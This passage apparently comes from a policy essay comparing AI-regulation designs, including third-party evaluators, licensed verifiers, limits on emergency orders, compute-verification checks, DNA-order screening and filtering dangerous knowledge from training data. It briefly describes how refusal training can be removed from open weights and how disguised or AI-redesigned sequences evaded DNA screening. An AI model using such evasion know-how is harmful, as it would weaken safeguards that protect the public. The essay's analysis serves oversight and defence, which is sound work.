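| Who publishes | METR | The evaluators | The developer, within 30 days |
| What the company may do | Remove non-public information | Remove confidential information and ask for a delay | Remove trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of information |
| What readers learn about gaps | Whether Anthropic removed anything and whether the findings depend on it | Apollo may explain the limits on its work | The kind of material removed and the reason |

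METR has the most freedom to speak, but Anthropic gave it that freedom voluntarily. A licensed verifier would have a legal right to see the evidence but no express right to publish anything, and its reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Officials could still see the full report, and the Commerce Department could decide that a developer had removed too much. A better law would also let the verifier publish its own summary.

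Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, likes that verifiers would compete and could lose their licences if their work failed. But a developer could pick the least demanding verifier. The risk of losing a licence should discourage lax work, but the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, which removes another reason to be careful. Some in the industry worry instead that audits would be too strict, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

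The Commerce Department, which would license the verifiers, also imposed the June controls on Anthropic. An administration hostile to a company could withdraw the licence of a verifier that had cleared that company's model. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences and for a yearly GAO review, but an official appointed by the commerce secretary would make the final decision.

Evaluators with this much access also learn things that would be as useful to a thief or spy as to the company. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

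### Limits on the power to refuse

An official who can hold back a model can use that power to punish its developer. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar danger in *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction because the law gave film-makers no prompt way to challenge a refusal. It held that a censor must approve a film within a short, fixed period or go to court, where the censor must prove the case and the decision must be quick.

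If model weights are speech, officials who want to stop someone publishing them would probably have to meet the same conditions. Legislators who followed Vagle's advice to protect speech in any licensing scheme would have to write the safeguards into the law themselves, because the Court held in a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks that rules don't need the full *Freedman* procedure if they apply regardless of what people say. Officials would argue that a rule about what a model can do meets that test.

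The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to get approval before a release, so a delay by officials wouldn't block a model the way it can block a film or a gun sale. But the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the procedure for such an order has weaker safeguards in some respects than *Freedman* requires.

| | Film censorship after *Freedman* | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act |
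| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to go to court | The censor | The developer |
| Who has to prove the case | The censor | The secretary, at a hearing in the department. In court, the developer must show that the order is arbitrary or unlawful |
| How long a ban can last before a court reviews it | A short, fixed period | Up to 45 days, unless the developer challenges the law itself as unconstitutional |
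| When it ends | When the court rules against the censor | After 90 days, unless the secretary renews it on new findings |

The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Under this bill, the government could have imposed and lifted them before any court looked at the evidence. Anthropic would still have been better off, because it would have received the preliminary reasons and could have asked for a hearing, where officials would have had to hand over the information they relied on. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

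The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would remove much of the improvised power that officials used in 2026, but an official could still restrict a model under export laws by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology away from China.

The standard for developers is also vague. A very large developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest people could disagree about that for almost any model. The department would have 180 days to write more detailed rules, after asking for public comments, which is a clear improvement on an unpublished framework.

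Expiry dates on government powers help less than their supporters hope. Congress repeatedly renewed several temporary surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act before letting them lapse in 2020. An expiry date still makes officials defend a power in public every few years.

### Checks that reveal little

Enforcing limits on AI development would require checking what companies do with their chips. Inspectors who could read everything on a company's computers would also see its trade secrets and its customers' conversations, and a central store of that data would attract thieves, as the keys for the Clipper chip would have. Researchers are therefore trying to build checks that confirm a single fact without revealing other data.

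Tim Fist and Saif Khan, writing in Noahpinion, list several ways to check what a data centre's computers are doing. Some chips can already produce a secure report about the code they are running. A meter on a data centre's power supply may show whether the machines are training a model or answering users, since the two jobs draw power differently. Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the computing and compare the results.

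An inspector can check how a company uses its computing by repeating a small random sample of the work. Suppose a company says it only answers customers' questions but secretly uses 5 percent of its computing to train a new model. If the inspector repeats one randomly chosen piece of work, the chance of missing the lie is 95 percent. With 60 pieces, the chance falls to 0.95^60, or about 5 percent, however large the data centre is. To protect customers' privacy, the inspector's machine would have to repeat the work in a sealed environment and report only whether the results match.

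None of these methods is mature. Barely 50 people in the world work on them, by what Fist and Khan call an optimistic count. Fist and Khan propose a contest in which teams get small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught. The methods also can't detect undeclared data centres, so intelligence agencies would still have to look for them. In nuclear arms control, the obvious precedent, the United States built satellites to watch for secret tests. Fist and Khan warn that until the technology works, an agreement to slow AI down might in practice have to stop it.

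### Defences that burden few people

Resilience restricts lawful users least, because it strengthens defences regardless of who has the dangerous technology. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet, when teenagers could write software that brought down major websites. Companies responded by improving their software, paying people to report flaws and learning to patch faster, and governments didn't restrict computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders knew their own systems better.

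Fist and Khan think more secure software might have prevented the June controls, because officials would have had less to fear from Fable. They propose a three-year effort to give defenders AI security tools and free computing power, and another project to automatically translate old, insecure code into a safer programming language.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet's recovery was painful and that attackers had the advantage for a while. They want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products, and they want organisations that can't defend themselves to get AI-assisted testing. They warn that none of this will happen without money and planning.

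In biology, the most promising checkpoint is the companies that make DNA to order, because someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence usually has to buy pieces of the DNA from them.

1. A customer sends the company a sequence.
2. Software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms.
3. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want it.
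4. The company fills the order or refuses it.

Most scientists would never notice the screening of DNA orders. But it has gaps, partly because American law doesn't require every company to screen. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied them. The following year Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. After its makers released a patch, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Fist and Khan want Congress to make screening compulsory.

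Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments still neglect this defensive work. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and local offices have to act, while many people can block a decision. A president acting alone can restrict an AI company in a day. Restrictions are also satisfying because they put the burden on the companies that created the risk. Politicians get very little credit when an attack fails because somebody patched a server. Those who want to avoid harsh controls have a strong reason to pay for defences now, because a government that neglects defences may later see no alternative to such controls.

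### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Ordinary safeguards work by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusal away. Some developers are trying to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Leicht thinks this research could help open-weight models survive in a political climate dominated by security concerns.

The simplest method is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing required and did no noticeable harm to the models' other abilities. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of relevant text.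 Earlier safeguards had usually failed much sooner. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in a question, so an attacker with the right documents would get some help.

Another method separates the dangerous knowledge inside the model. Researchers working with Anthropic reported in December 2025 that they had steered biology knowledge into a fixed set of parameters during training and then deleted those parameters. An attacker needed seven times as much retraining to restore the knowledge as when it had been removed after training by a leading method. The model had only 254 million parameters. Amodei called related work on "modular training" promising in his July statement.

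Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so nobody can be sure that the paper's results will hold at that size. Its methods may also suit biology better than hacking. A model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how to grow a virus, but most of what makes it good at finding and fixing software flaws also makes it good at exploiting them. Virologists would lose an assistant unless a company gave them vetted access to a full version. Developers abroad could also ignore the methods.

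These methods are worth funding, but a law requiring them as soon as they exist would repeat the mistake of New Jersey's smart-gun mandate.

### The designs side by side

| Fear | Design | Nearest precedent | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules meant for giants will crush small developers | Duties that start above a certain size | SB 53 | Easy to apply, but the line dates as training gets cheaper |
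| Safeguards will block defenders along with attackers | Vetted access to a less restricted model | Handgun permits | Helped Anthropic keep Fable on sale, but leaves out people without institutions |
| Companies will endanger teenagers or treat adults like children | Age prediction | Age checks on pornography sites | In use since January 2026, with a privacy cost for adults whom the software misjudges |
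| Companies will hide risks, or the state will take over | Independent evaluators | Financial auditors | METR published a disagreement with Anthropic, but most of its best evidence stayed secret |
| Officials will block models for bad reasons | Written reasons, deadlines, court review and expiry dates | *Freedman v. Maryland* | Established for film censorship, only proposed for AI |
| Monitoring of chips will expose private data | Checks that confirm one fact | Nuclear arms control | Some parts exist, but none is mature |
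| Dangerous abilities will spread whatever the law says | Patching and DNA screening | Internet security | Patching worked for the early internet after a painful start, but DNA screening has gaps |
| Nobody can recall published weights | Training that leaves out dangerous knowledge | Smart guns | Good results in small models, mostly for biology |
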